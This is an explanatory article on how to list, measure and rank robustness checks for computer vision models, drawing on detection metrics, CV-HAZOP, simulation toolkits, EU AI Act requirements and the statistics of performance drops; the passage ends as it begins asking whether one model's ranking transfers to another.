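# Prioritising robustness checks for computer vision systems

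## What is a robustness check, and why do the checks need an order?

Computer vision is the automatic extraction of information from images. A computer vision system has one or more cameras, a model, and the software or machinery that acts on the model's output. The model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that has learned its task from example images. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, factories use them to find defects, and carmakers use them to spot pedestrians. Developers usually score a model on images much like the ones it learned from, so the score is a poor guide to how well the model will work in fog, behind a dirty lens or on a new camera.

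A robustness check tests how well the system performs under one condition or several combined. A condition is one specific change to the scene, the camera or the image, such as fog at a given density. The simplest check scores the model on unaltered images and again under the condition, then subtracts the second score from the first to get the performance drop. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy often falls by as much as 30 to 40% between clean and naturally degraded images, though the models it covers are now at least five years old.

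### What a model outputs, and how people score it

An image classifier assigns one class, such as "stop sign" or "fracture", to a whole picture. Its accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly.

An object detector has more to get right. It outputs a list of boxes, each with its corner coordinates, a class and a confidence score, and the tester has to match these boxes to the real objects before counting anything. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. If the IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5, and the class agrees, the box counts as a true positive (TP). A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A real object without a box is a false negative (FN), or miss. Three ratios follow:

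- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of boxes that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a street scene with nine objects, of which the detector finds five, with no false alarms. Precision is 5/5, or 100%, while recall is 5/9, about 56%, and the miss rate is about 44%. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains why plain accuracy doesn't help here: nobody labels the regions where there is nothing to find, so nobody can count how often the detector correctly draws no box.

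Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold a predicted box must meet to count. Raising the threshold normally reduces false alarms but increases misses. Average precision avoids relying on a single threshold by plotting precision against recall as the threshold varies and taking the area under the curve. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gives its two common versions. mAP@50 accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages the results at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so gives tighter boxes higher scores.

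For pedestrian detection, many researchers prefer the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes it as the preferred metric in applications such as autonomous driving. Because a lower miss rate is better, the subtraction that defines the drop must be reversed.

A segmentation model assigns every pixel a class, such as road, person or sky. The tester computes the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each class, then averages over the classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

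The right score depends on how the output will be used. Zouzou and colleagues work on a landing aid that crops the camera image to the detected runway and then locates the runway's corners. A box can have a high IoU and still cut off a corner, and with fewer than three visible corners the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable. They therefore also measure how much of the runway lies inside the box, and require the box to contain all of it. A robustness check that measured only IoU could miss a condition that makes the boxes cut off corners.

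### Distribution shift, corruption and adversarial change

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model trained on one hospital's images does worse at another hospital with different equipment. Nothing is wrong with the new images, and a doctor would read them without trouble.

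A corruption is a degradation of the image, such as noise, compression or blur from a fast-moving camera, that arises by accident or that a tester simulates. An adversarial change is one that somebody makes on purpose to cause an error, such as putting a printed sticker on a stop sign so that a car's camera fails to recognise the sign.

The literature disagrees about whether corruption is a kind of distribution shift. Wang and colleagues say it is. Drenkow and colleagues separate the two. They count moving a street-sign model to another country as a shift, because the signs, languages and scenery all change, but they treat a rare snowfall in the original country as an unlikely draw from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues' usage fits the plain definition above better, because snow that was absent from the training images is a difference from them like any other. But the narrower usage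 helps with planning, because a new country changes every image from the first day, while snow is intermittent and a planner has to ask how often it occurs.

Frequency has a different meaning for adversarial changes, because a person chooses the change and when to make it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness by how each is computed. Corruption robustness is a model's average performance over a set of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the worst performance that any change within a small size limit can produce for that particular model, so it can be terrible even when the average is excellent.

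### More conditions than anyone can test

For their ImageNet-C benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich simulated 15 types of corruption at five levels of intensity, which makes a manageable 75 conditions. But real weather combines corruptions. A car's camera in the rain at dusk has noise, blur and droplets on the lens at the same time. Fifteen types form 105 pairs (15 × 14 / 2), and each pair has 25 combinations of intensity (5 × 5), so testing every pair adds 2,625 conditions.

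The table extends the count, assuming 5,000 test images per condition, the size of a common detection test set, and a running time of 9.06 milliseconds per image. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) gives that running time for YOLOv8, a fast detector. The table leaves out the time needed to create the corrupted images.

| Corruptions at once | Conditions | Images to process | Running time |
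|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75 | 375,000 | about 1 hour |
| Two | 2,625 | 13 million | about 33 hours |
| Three | 56,875 | 284 million | about 30 days |
| Four | 853,125 | 4.3 billion | about 15 months |

Even these figures are low. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point out that the order of two degradations generally matters. Blur applied after noise smooths the noise away, while noise applied after blur stays sharp. Counting both orders doubles the pairs to 5,250. Their own collection has 59 types, some of which overlap because it merges three earlier sets. At five levels each, these make 295 single conditions and 42,775 pairs.

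A team could simply run all the pairs in simulation, since 33 hours on one processor is not much and a corrupted copy of a picture can usually keep the original's labels. But it is unclear how far to trust the results. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a multi-company study of how firms test automated driving, named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully in simulation. These make up much of what a vision check tests, so at least some checks need real images, which cost far more.

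*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, which professional annotators labelled pixel by pixel. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, so labelling the four conditions took about 13,200 hours. At the same rate, labelling a thousand real images for each of the 75 conditions would take nearly 250,000 hours. Boxes are quicker to draw than pixel outlines, but Gohari and colleagues, who needed only boxes, still call manual labelling of such data prohibitively laborious. They extracted 156,345 images from drives in 25 combinations of route, weather and light, and labelled 750 by hand, 30 per combination.

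Driving adds to the expense. *Physics-Based Simulation Solutions for Testing Performance of Sensors and Perception Algorithm* describes physical weather tests, whether in a laboratory or on the road, as slow, costly and limited in the conditions they cover. Test tracks do not solve the problem either, because their operators cannot reproduce the same weather on demand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists this among the limits of proving grounds.

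Even if a team ran all 2,625 pairs and trusted every number, it would still have to decide which of the 2,625 performance drops to address.

### Testing, fixing and stopping

"Prioritising robustness checks" can mean deciding what to test first, what to fix first, or when to stop, and people often conflate these decisions.

Drenkow and colleagues distinguish a "robustness evaluation", which is a set of experiments, from a "robustness tactic", which is an attempt to improve the model by changing its data, architecture or training. The two need different orders because they serve different purposes. An evaluation gives the team information, so it is most useful when the team is unsure of the result and might act differently because of it. The priority of a tactic, which is meant to improve performance, depends on how much harm it prevents relative to the resources it requires.

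The results of Gohari and colleagues show how much the order for testing can differ from the order for fixing. On an unlit highway at night, all three of their detectors did badly, with mAP@50:95 scores of 12.9, 25.6 and 26.8%. Another test there would teach a team very little, but the condition belongs near the top of the list for fixing, or for a rule against operating there after dark. The study has scenarios for rain and for darkness but none for the two together, so nobody can tell from its results whether the detectors have a problem with rain at night. If a car will drive on wet nights, its team has good reason to test that combination soon, but no reason yet to fix anything.

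The list for fixing also has different entries: they are repairs rather than conditions, and some repairs affect many conditions at once. For example, Gohari and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on images that a larger model had labelled automatically, and its score rose by 28.7 points in highway fog, 32.7 points in low sun on residential streets, and 16.0 points on average. A serious weakness with no known fix may have to wait, or may need a second sensor instead of a better model.

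A team can sensibly stop testing when the untested conditions could no longer change its decision to operate the system, or when another test would cost more than its result is worth. Finishing every check on the list is not a usable criterion, given the counts above.

### Why the largest drop need not come first

One way to order the checks is by performance drop, the quantity that benchmarks report. In Gohari and colleagues' data, only the campus route has a reference in good light, where YOLOv8 scored 41.7%. Its score fell by 12.0 points in direct sunlight, 10.8 in snow, 5.0 in fog and 3.0 in rain, so sorting by drop would put snow well ahead of rain. I would not rely on the exact order, since each figure is based on 30 images and the other two detectors scored higher in fog than in good light, probably because of what happened to be in the pictures.

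The second quantity is likelihood, which is how often the condition occurs while the system is in use or, for an attack, how feasible it is to carry out. Drenkow and colleagues mention Egypt and Florida as places where snow is improbable. A large drop in performance in snow matters little to an operator there, while a small drop when it rains could matter every week in Bergen.

The third quantity is consequence, or how much harm a failure does. In the street scene with nine objects, one of the four misses was a cyclist. Precision was still 100%, but the scene scored zero on the safety metric proposed in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, because a collision with a cyclist at that speed would probably be fatal. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, similarly argue that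 missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car is worse than missing one in a distant crowd. They calculate a distance of 22 metres for automatic emergency braking from 30 km/h and score clearly visible pedestrians nearer than that separately. Two conditions with the same overall miss rate can therefore differ in consequence, because the people missed may be far down the pavement or on the crossing.

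Suppose dense fog removes most of a delivery robot's detection score, but comes on only two mornings a year, when the operator keeps the robot indoors anyway. Low sun removes a tenth of the score every clear afternoon, just as children are walking home along the route. Low sun is the more urgent problem despite the smaller drop. However, a condition that occurs once a year and kills someone can outweigh a daily nuisance. The standard way to compare such cases is expected loss, the average harm from failures with each outcome weighted by its probability.

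## Which conditions belong on the list?

A team can only rank conditions that someone has listed. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C come with a list, but it covers corruptions that a program can apply to almost any photograph, whatever the camera or site. To learn what could go wrong with its own system, a team needs a method for finding conditions, and one well-documented method comes from the chemical industry.

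### CV-HAZOP

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, to work out how a plant might depart from its design. For each quantity that describes a part of the plant, such as the flow through a pipe, they ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), apparently for the first time.

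They treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every stage, and they call anything that causes such a loss a "hazard". The word refers only to the vision task and does not imply that anyone gets hurt.

The analysis has five steps:

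1. Model the whole process, from the light source to the algorithm.
2. Divide it into locations. CV-HAZOP has seven: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm.
3. List the parameters that describe each location. For the medium these are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.
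4. Choose the guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). The team added ten for space and time, such as "close / remote" and "faster / slower".
5. Apply every guide word to every parameter, write down what the combination could mean and what it would do to the image, and record any hazard that follows.

This procedure readily identifies fog, by combining the location "medium", the parameter "transparency" and the guide word "less". The guide word "other than" means a complete substitution, such as a lamp that casts a different pattern of light from the one expected. The method is more useful for hazards that few people would think of unprompted, such as the last three in this simplified extract from the list.

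| Location and parameter | Guide word | What happens | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | The camera overexposes lit objects |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure time is too short | Details vanish in the dark image |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
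| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the aperture's outline | The algorithm takes the outline for an object |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Several people, including at least three of the four authors for each location, worked through the combinations separately and then compared their answers. Some combinations have several meanings and others have none, and the final list has 947 entries. The work took the four authors and six outside experts a year.

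No team needs all 947 entries. The first step is to define the task and the operating domain (the places, times, weather and uses for which the system is approved) and remove entries that cannot arise there. For stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras, six experts removed 552 entries, set aside another 106 that nobody could judge from the images alone, and kept 289.

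The shortened list can then be used to measure a test dataset's coverage, which is the share of relevant hazards that appear in it at least once. The KITTI dataset, with 194 image pairs from street driving, contained 76 of the 289 relevant hazards, or 26%. Two indoor sets from the Middlebury benchmark contained 57 and 34, or 20% and 12%. Each missing hazard roughly describes a picture to add. But coverage gives every hazard the same weight, however rare or harmless, so it doesn't show which gaps to fill first.

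### Testing the checklist

Experts can list hazards that turn out to cause no trouble, so Zendel and colleagues tested whether stereo algorithms made more errors around the hazards they had found. These algorithms match points between the left and right images and measure the shift, or disparity, which is larger for nearer objects. The team outlined the hazards and ran six algorithms on the three datasets. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference.

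The KITTI results were erratic because reflective, transparent or very dark surfaces disturb the laser scanner that supplies the reference distances, as well as the cameras. Reference values existed for 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines. In tests with real images, a condition that causes errors can therefore also remove the data needed to measure them.

In a larger follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote the entries for stereo vision as descriptions of what a test image must show, because they found that different analysts read the same generic entry in different ways. This left 117 hazards. They surveyed 28 datasets and analysed those that were public, had reference data and contained at least ten test images: the Middlebury and KITTI sets, the HCI road scenes, the animated film *Sintel* and the computer-generated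 Freiburg set. At least two people examined each dataset. They found usable examples of 48 hazards, and 50 appeared in none of the datasets. The other 19 presumably had only disputed examples, or examples that were too small or lacked reference data.

The team then ran a set of stereo algorithms (nine according to the abstract, though the text names eight) and sorted the frames by the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than four. Frames with a listed hazard were over-represented among those with at least 20% of pixels wrong and under-represented among those with fewer than 10% wrong. This held for every algorithm on every dataset. For *Sintel*, 13 hazard frames separated the algorithms about as well as 13 random frames, and a hazard frame also comes with a likely reason for the failure.

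Hazard frames and difficult frames overlap partly because of how the analysts chose the hazard frames. When several images showed a hazard, they preferred one with no other hazard in it, and otherwise took the image with the strongest and largest effect. The 2015 comparison with random boxes is therefore better evidence. Both studies support the claim that the conditions on the list are hard, but neither tests whether the list includes all the hard conditions, which a team that relies on a checklist also needs to know.

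There is some reason to doubt this for current models, because only one of the eight named algorithms uses a neural network, and a neural network can fail even when no information has been lost, as with the scans from another hospital. A method that looks for lost information may miss this kind of distribution shift, so a team should add its own questions about new sites, new equipment and unfamiliar objects. The checklist is not limited to stereo, though. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, lists a later application to semantic labelling in the WildDash benchmark.

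The 2017 study lists 32 of the hazards that no dataset contained as suggestions for new tests. Half are border cases, such as a scene with a prominent rainbow, in which the system should still produce meaningful output. The other half are negative test cases, in which the algorithm is expected to fail but should do so in a defined way, for instance by marking part of its output as invalid. A performance drop is the wrong score for a negative test case, because the tester wants to know whether the system detected the problem. Eleven of the 16 negative cases concern the camera itself, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one lens and swapped colour channels. Datasets presumably lack these cases because researchers clean and adjust their cameras before recording.

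### Starting from the camera, or from a table of known risks

Camera faults are easier to find with a failure modes and effects analysis. The analyst goes through the camera's components, such as the lens, image sensor and electronics, and works out how each can fail and what would follow. For example, the lens can crack, mist over or get dirty, and the sensor can lose pixels. The result is likely to be more thorough on hardware than a general checklist, but it misses problems that occur while every component works, such as those caused by a mirror across the street or a row of identical posts. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over this method because HAZOP suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because its guide words prompt ideas. A team that builds or buys a particular camera can reasonably use both methods.

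A third option is to start from an existing table. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, applies simulated degradations to images. Its documentation includes *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, which lists 20 factors with the effect, root cause and affected platforms for each. For clouds, the effect is hidden targets or reduced contrast, the root cause is in the optical path, and the affected platforms are drones, wide-area aerial cameras and satellites. A team can delete the rows that don't apply to its system, such as clouds for a camera on a warehouse gate.

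The platform labels are only a rough guide. The catalogue assigns high-frequency vibration to ground and sea platforms but not to drones, although rotors also shake a camera. It also rates the severity of some factors as "low" or "high" without explaining what the rating measures. Fog is rated "high" and poor focus "low", but a badly focused camera could be useless all year, so the severity ratings shouldn't be used as a ranking.

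The catalogue has 20 entries, compared with 947 in CV-HAZOP, so it is far quicker to use. It also includes several conditions that a study of single images would tend to miss, such as unstable frame rates and a video feed that cuts out.

### What easy simulation leaves out

NRTK lists a simulator of its own for eight of the 20 factors, and they are unevenly spread.

| Group | Examples | Factors | With an NRTK simulator |
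|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Glare, shadows | 4 | 1 |
| Geometry | Unfamiliar viewing angle | 1 | 0 |
| Environment | Fog, dirt on the lens | 4 | 2 |
| Optics | Vibration, poor focus | 5 | 5 |
| Data integrity | Compression errors, failed video feed | 6 | 0 |

An earlier version of the NRTK catalogue pointed to another software library's functions for simulating dirt, shadows and glare. Even counting those functions, nine factors still have no simulator, including all six in the data-integrity group.

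A team that tested only what the toolkit can simulate would learn a lot about blur but nothing about a frozen video feed. Its report would probably have no row for frozen feeds, and a reader could easily assume the system handles them well. The simplest remedy is to keep every relevant condition on the list and mark it "simulated", "tested on real images" or "untested".

Conditions that change the viewpoint, the timing or the contents of the scene tend to be missing together, because they are hard to simulate from a stored photograph. A program can blur the photograph by changing its pixels, but it can't easily show the same street from a higher camera, because the photograph doesn't contain the roofs of the cars. Even where a simulator exists, it may reproduce only part of the condition. For example, painting droplets onto a picture of a dry street doesn't add reflections to the road or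 give the pedestrians umbrellas.

According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, dated November 2025, the developers were still collecting real degraded images to compare with their simulations. They recommend the toolkit for early screening and advise against using it as the only validation or for regulatory certification. They also warn that simulated effects applied one after another may not match effects that occur together in the real world.

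Simulation does have one large advantage, which is that testers can control the hazard. Real photographs come with no record of where the difficult regions are or how strong the effect is. *UnrealStereo* (2016) describes a tool that makes virtual objects shinier or more transparent by degrees, so that a tester can see how a stereo algorithm gets worse and where it fails. A single real example of a hazard can't show this. It makes sense to use simulation to find the intensity at which a system starts to fail, and then to collect real images near that intensity.

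### Finding conditions in a model's errors

Checklists depend on somebody thinking of the condition. Another approach starts from the model's mistakes and looks for what they have in common.

The tester first runs the model on a large, varied set of labelled images and marks each result as right or wrong. A second neural network converts every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A clustering program then groups images with similar embeddings, and the tester looks for groups with an unusually high error rate. Finally, a person or a model that can describe images looks through each of these groups and proposes a feature that its images share.

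The analysis has to include correct results as well as failures. Suppose a detector fails on 500 of 10,000 images, a rate of 5%. If 200 of those failures are among 4,000 night scenes, the rate at night is also 5%, so they don't suggest a problem with darkness. But suppose the detector also fails on 24 of 40 images of wet cobblestones. That is a rate of 60%, when the average rate would produce only two failures.

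Wet cobblestones are still only a suspected cause of errors. A search through hundreds of groups of images will turn up a few with poor results by chance, and these images may share something else, such as coming from one old town with narrow streets. The tester should collect new images of wet cobblestones and compare them with images of dry ones from the same streets. If the system still does worse on the wet ones, wet cobblestones belong on the list.

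Grouping failures can reveal weaknesses that no expert would have guessed, including the distribution shifts that CV-HAZOP handles poorly. But it cannot find a condition that is absent from the images. If nobody drove in snow, there will be no group of snow failures, whereas applying a guide word to the weather would readily suggest snow. The groups also depend on how the tester defines an error. Zendel and colleagues warned in 2017 that looking for hazards among the most difficult frames can introduce a large bias towards the chosen metric and repeat whatever is already overrepresented in the dataset. If the score ignores how far away a missed pedestrian was, the largest groups may consist of distant people who were in no danger.

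### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some developers will have a legal reason to draw up such a list. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect safety or fundamental rights, for example in healthcare or law enforcement. The article does not specify which weather, lighting or camera conditions to test.

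Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise the EU AI Act for setting general goals without metrics or thresholds. They argue that robustness means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes. They compare two medical studies that both use convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. In one, researchers tested a system that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers trained a system to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on American ones. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about either system's main risk by running the other system's test.

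The example also suggests why a list in the Act itself would have worked badly. Tamponi and colleagues want the detail in standards, with shared terms, a catalogue of relevant changes for each field, and a repository to which developers can propose new methods. The provider must still find the conditions, because Article 9 requires a risk-management process that identifies foreseeable risks. A CV-HAZOP could plausibly be part of that process, especially if the team recorded which entries it struck out and why.

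A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request to support the law, is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which later slipped to early 2026. As of late 2025, Tamponi and colleagues found only one international robustness standard that Europe had adopted, the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Europe had not yet adopted the second part, on mathematical proofs of robustness. A third part, on adversarial robustness and distribution shift, was still planned, as was a separate specification for computer vision.

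The delay helped to push back the law's dates. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them so that standards and guidelines would be ready first, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Pala (2026) in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

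Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only gained time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too demanding, while Tamponi and colleagues object that they are not specific enough. Both objections can hold, since a strict requirement with no stated test is expensive to meet and hard to enforce.

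The postponement also allows more systems to escape the Act. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, points out that systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their makers change them substantially, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 31 December 2030. A stand-alone vision system that goes on sale to private firms in November 2027 may never have to meet Article 15.

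## How large is the performance drop, and when can two drops be compared?

A team can measure how far the score falls under each condition on its list. The difference in points is the absolute drop, and dividing it by the score on unaltered images gives the relative drop.

A detector whose score falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. With one model and one set of unaltered images, the conditions rank in the same order by either measure, because each relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the same score on the unaltered images.

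The choice between absolute and relative drop matters when the starting scores differ, as they do between models or sites. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot-control models under disturbances in simulation. AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95.0% to 49.7%, and UniVLA's fell from 79.0% to 39.7%. AVA-VLA therefore had the larger absolute drop (45.3 points against 39.3) but the smaller relative drop (47.7% against 49.8%).

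A relative drop also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rate. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, it loses about 2% of its accuracy, but its error rate doubles. The absolute change is two percentage points on either measure, so it is safer to rank by.

### Corruption error compares models

ImageNet-C uses a different measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, wanted to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. For each type, they add up a model's error rates at the five levels of intensity and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

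corruption error = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5) / (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 + A5)

E1 is the model's error rate at level 1, A1 is AlexNet's, and so on. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 on every type by construction. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7.

DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mean corruption error (mCE) is lower, at 73.4. Someone who expects a broad mixture of poor-quality images might reasonably prefer DenseNet-121.

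Corruption error, which divides a model's error rate by AlexNet's under the same condition, is no use for ranking conditions because it doesn't show how far the model's accuracy drops in each one. Suppose a model gets 25% of unaltered images wrong, 60% of foggy ones and 36% of overly bright ones. Its accuracy drops by 35 points in fog and 11 in bright light. But if AlexNet gets 80% of the foggy images and 40% of the bright ones wrong, the model's corruption error is 75 for fog and 90 for brightness, which makes brightness look like the weak point.

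Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unaltered images before dividing. ResNet was no more robust than AlexNet by that measure, and they conclude that most of the apparent progress came from better overall accuracy. This version still divides by AlexNet's results, so it has the same problem for a planner.

The equal weights are a second obstacle. Seven of the 15 types are noise or blur, so these carry 47% of the weight in the mCE whether the camera is fixed to a wall or mounted on a drone. Snow and frost carry another 13%, whatever the local climate. Chen and colleagues also weight their disturbances equally, but they note that a robot with frequent communication delays may need different priorities. A team should therefore use a benchmark's separate results rather than its average.

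### What "intensity 3" means

Many benchmarks number their intensities from 1 to 5, which makes it tempting to compare fog at level 3 with blur at level 3. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, gives the settings behind the numbers:

| Corruption | What the setting controls | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Spread of the random changes to pixel values | 8 | 24 | 40 |
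| Motion blur | Length of the smear, in pixels | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Fog | Share of white mixed into the image | 12% | 28% | 44% |
| Darkening | Share of the brightness that remains | 85% | 55% | 30% |

A seven-pixel smear and 28% white are not the same amount of change in any sense. If blur has the larger drop at level 3, that may be only because the benchmark's designers chose a harsher setting for blur.

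Corruptions with the same name can differ in strength. Becker and colleagues compared two programs for "Gaussian blur" and found that their five levels do not match. They suggest measuring how much each level changes the image with three standard metrics, PSNR (based on differences between pixels), SSIM (based on local structure) and LPIPS (based on features that a neural network extracts). This shows whether a level 3 is unusually mild or harsh. They use the measurements only to describe the change in the image, because two corruptions with the same PSNR can differ greatly in how difficult they are for a detector.

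The size of the drop also depends on what a corruption was designed for. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that corruptions designed as stress tests generally lowered detectors' scores more than distortions designed for research on image quality. If a team mixes the two kinds in one ranking, the order may reflect these different purposes.

Physical units solve part of this problem. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. In uniform fog with visibility V, an object at distance d keeps about e^(−3d/V) of its contrast. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. The level 3 fog in *COD10K-C* leaves 72% of the contrast everywhere in the image. Real fog would leave that much for an object 11 metres away in 100-metre visibility, or 110 metres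 away in one-kilometre visibility, but it would reduce contrast less for nearer objects and more for farther ones.

A team can look up how often visibility at an airport falls below 100 metres, but weather services don't record severity levels such as "fog 3". Similarly, the team can use a cheap meter to measure the lux (the amount of light falling on a surface) at a loading bay at night, then test at that value. With these measurements, it can meaningfully compare the drops at the worst fog and the worst darkness it expects the system to handle, although the two still aren't equal amounts of change.

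An alternative is to find the intensity at which the system starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, increase a simulated condition step by step until the detector's output no longer matches its output on the clear image, then average that intensity over all images. Over seven weather and lighting conditions, the average was 71.9% of full strength for the detector Faster R-CNN and about 43% for two YOLO models. The test used only 100 images, and a percentage of a simulator's full strength, like a level from 1 to 5, is not a physical measurement. The method also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in the clear image but finds her in light fog counts as a failure. With true labels and visibility in metres, though, the same search could produce a usable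 rule, such as keeping the vehicle indoors when visibility is below 150 metres.

### How many images a ranking needs

Suppose a team runs a classifier on 500 photographs, then runs it again on the same photographs with simulated fog added. Some answers go from right to wrong, and a few borderline ones go from wrong to right. If b and c are these two shares of the 500, the drop in accuracy is b − c.

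To find the uncertainty, score each image 1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is b − c. The average of their squares is b + c, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so for n images:

standard error of the drop = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

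If b is 0.05 and c is 0.02, then fog changed 25 of the 500 predictions from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The drop is 3 points and the standard error is √(0.0691 / 500), or 1.18 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. On this evidence the team can't rank fog above a condition with a drop of 2 points.

Using the same photographs twice makes the estimate of the drop much more precise. If the team had used 500 clear photographs and 500 different foggy ones, with scores of 90% and 87%, the interval would run from about −0.9 to 6.9 points and would not rule out zero. Matching the precision of the paired test would take nearly 1,500 photographs in each set. Pairing is easy with simulated corruptions but difficult with real weather, because the traffic changes before the fog arrives.

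The team can compare two conditions without the unaltered images, because the score on those images cancels out when one drop is subtracted from the other. Suppose the classifier gets 3% of the images right in rain but wrong in fog, and the reverse is true for 2%. The drop for fog is then 1 point larger than the drop for rain, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 3 points. If those shares stayed the same, the team would need more than 1,900 images for the interval to exclude zero.

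The formula assumes that the images are independent, but 500 frames from five drives are not, since one difficult junction may appear in 60 of them. The formula also needs each image to be scored as right or wrong, while a detector's mAP is calculated over the whole set. Bootstrapping deals with both problems. The team draws whole drives at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as it started with, then recalculates the drop. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval, although five drives are still too few to make it trustworthy.

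In a long list of conditions, the one with the largest measured drop is likely to look worse than it is. If 75 conditions all had a true drop of 3 points, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 1.18 points, the largest measured drop would probably be close to 6 points. It makes sense to measure the top few conditions again on new images, and to group conditions whose intervals overlap heavily instead of ranking them individually.

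### Does one model's ranking hold for another?

Testing would take much less work if a team could reuse a ranking from a published benchmark. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this works for some conditions and fails badly for others.

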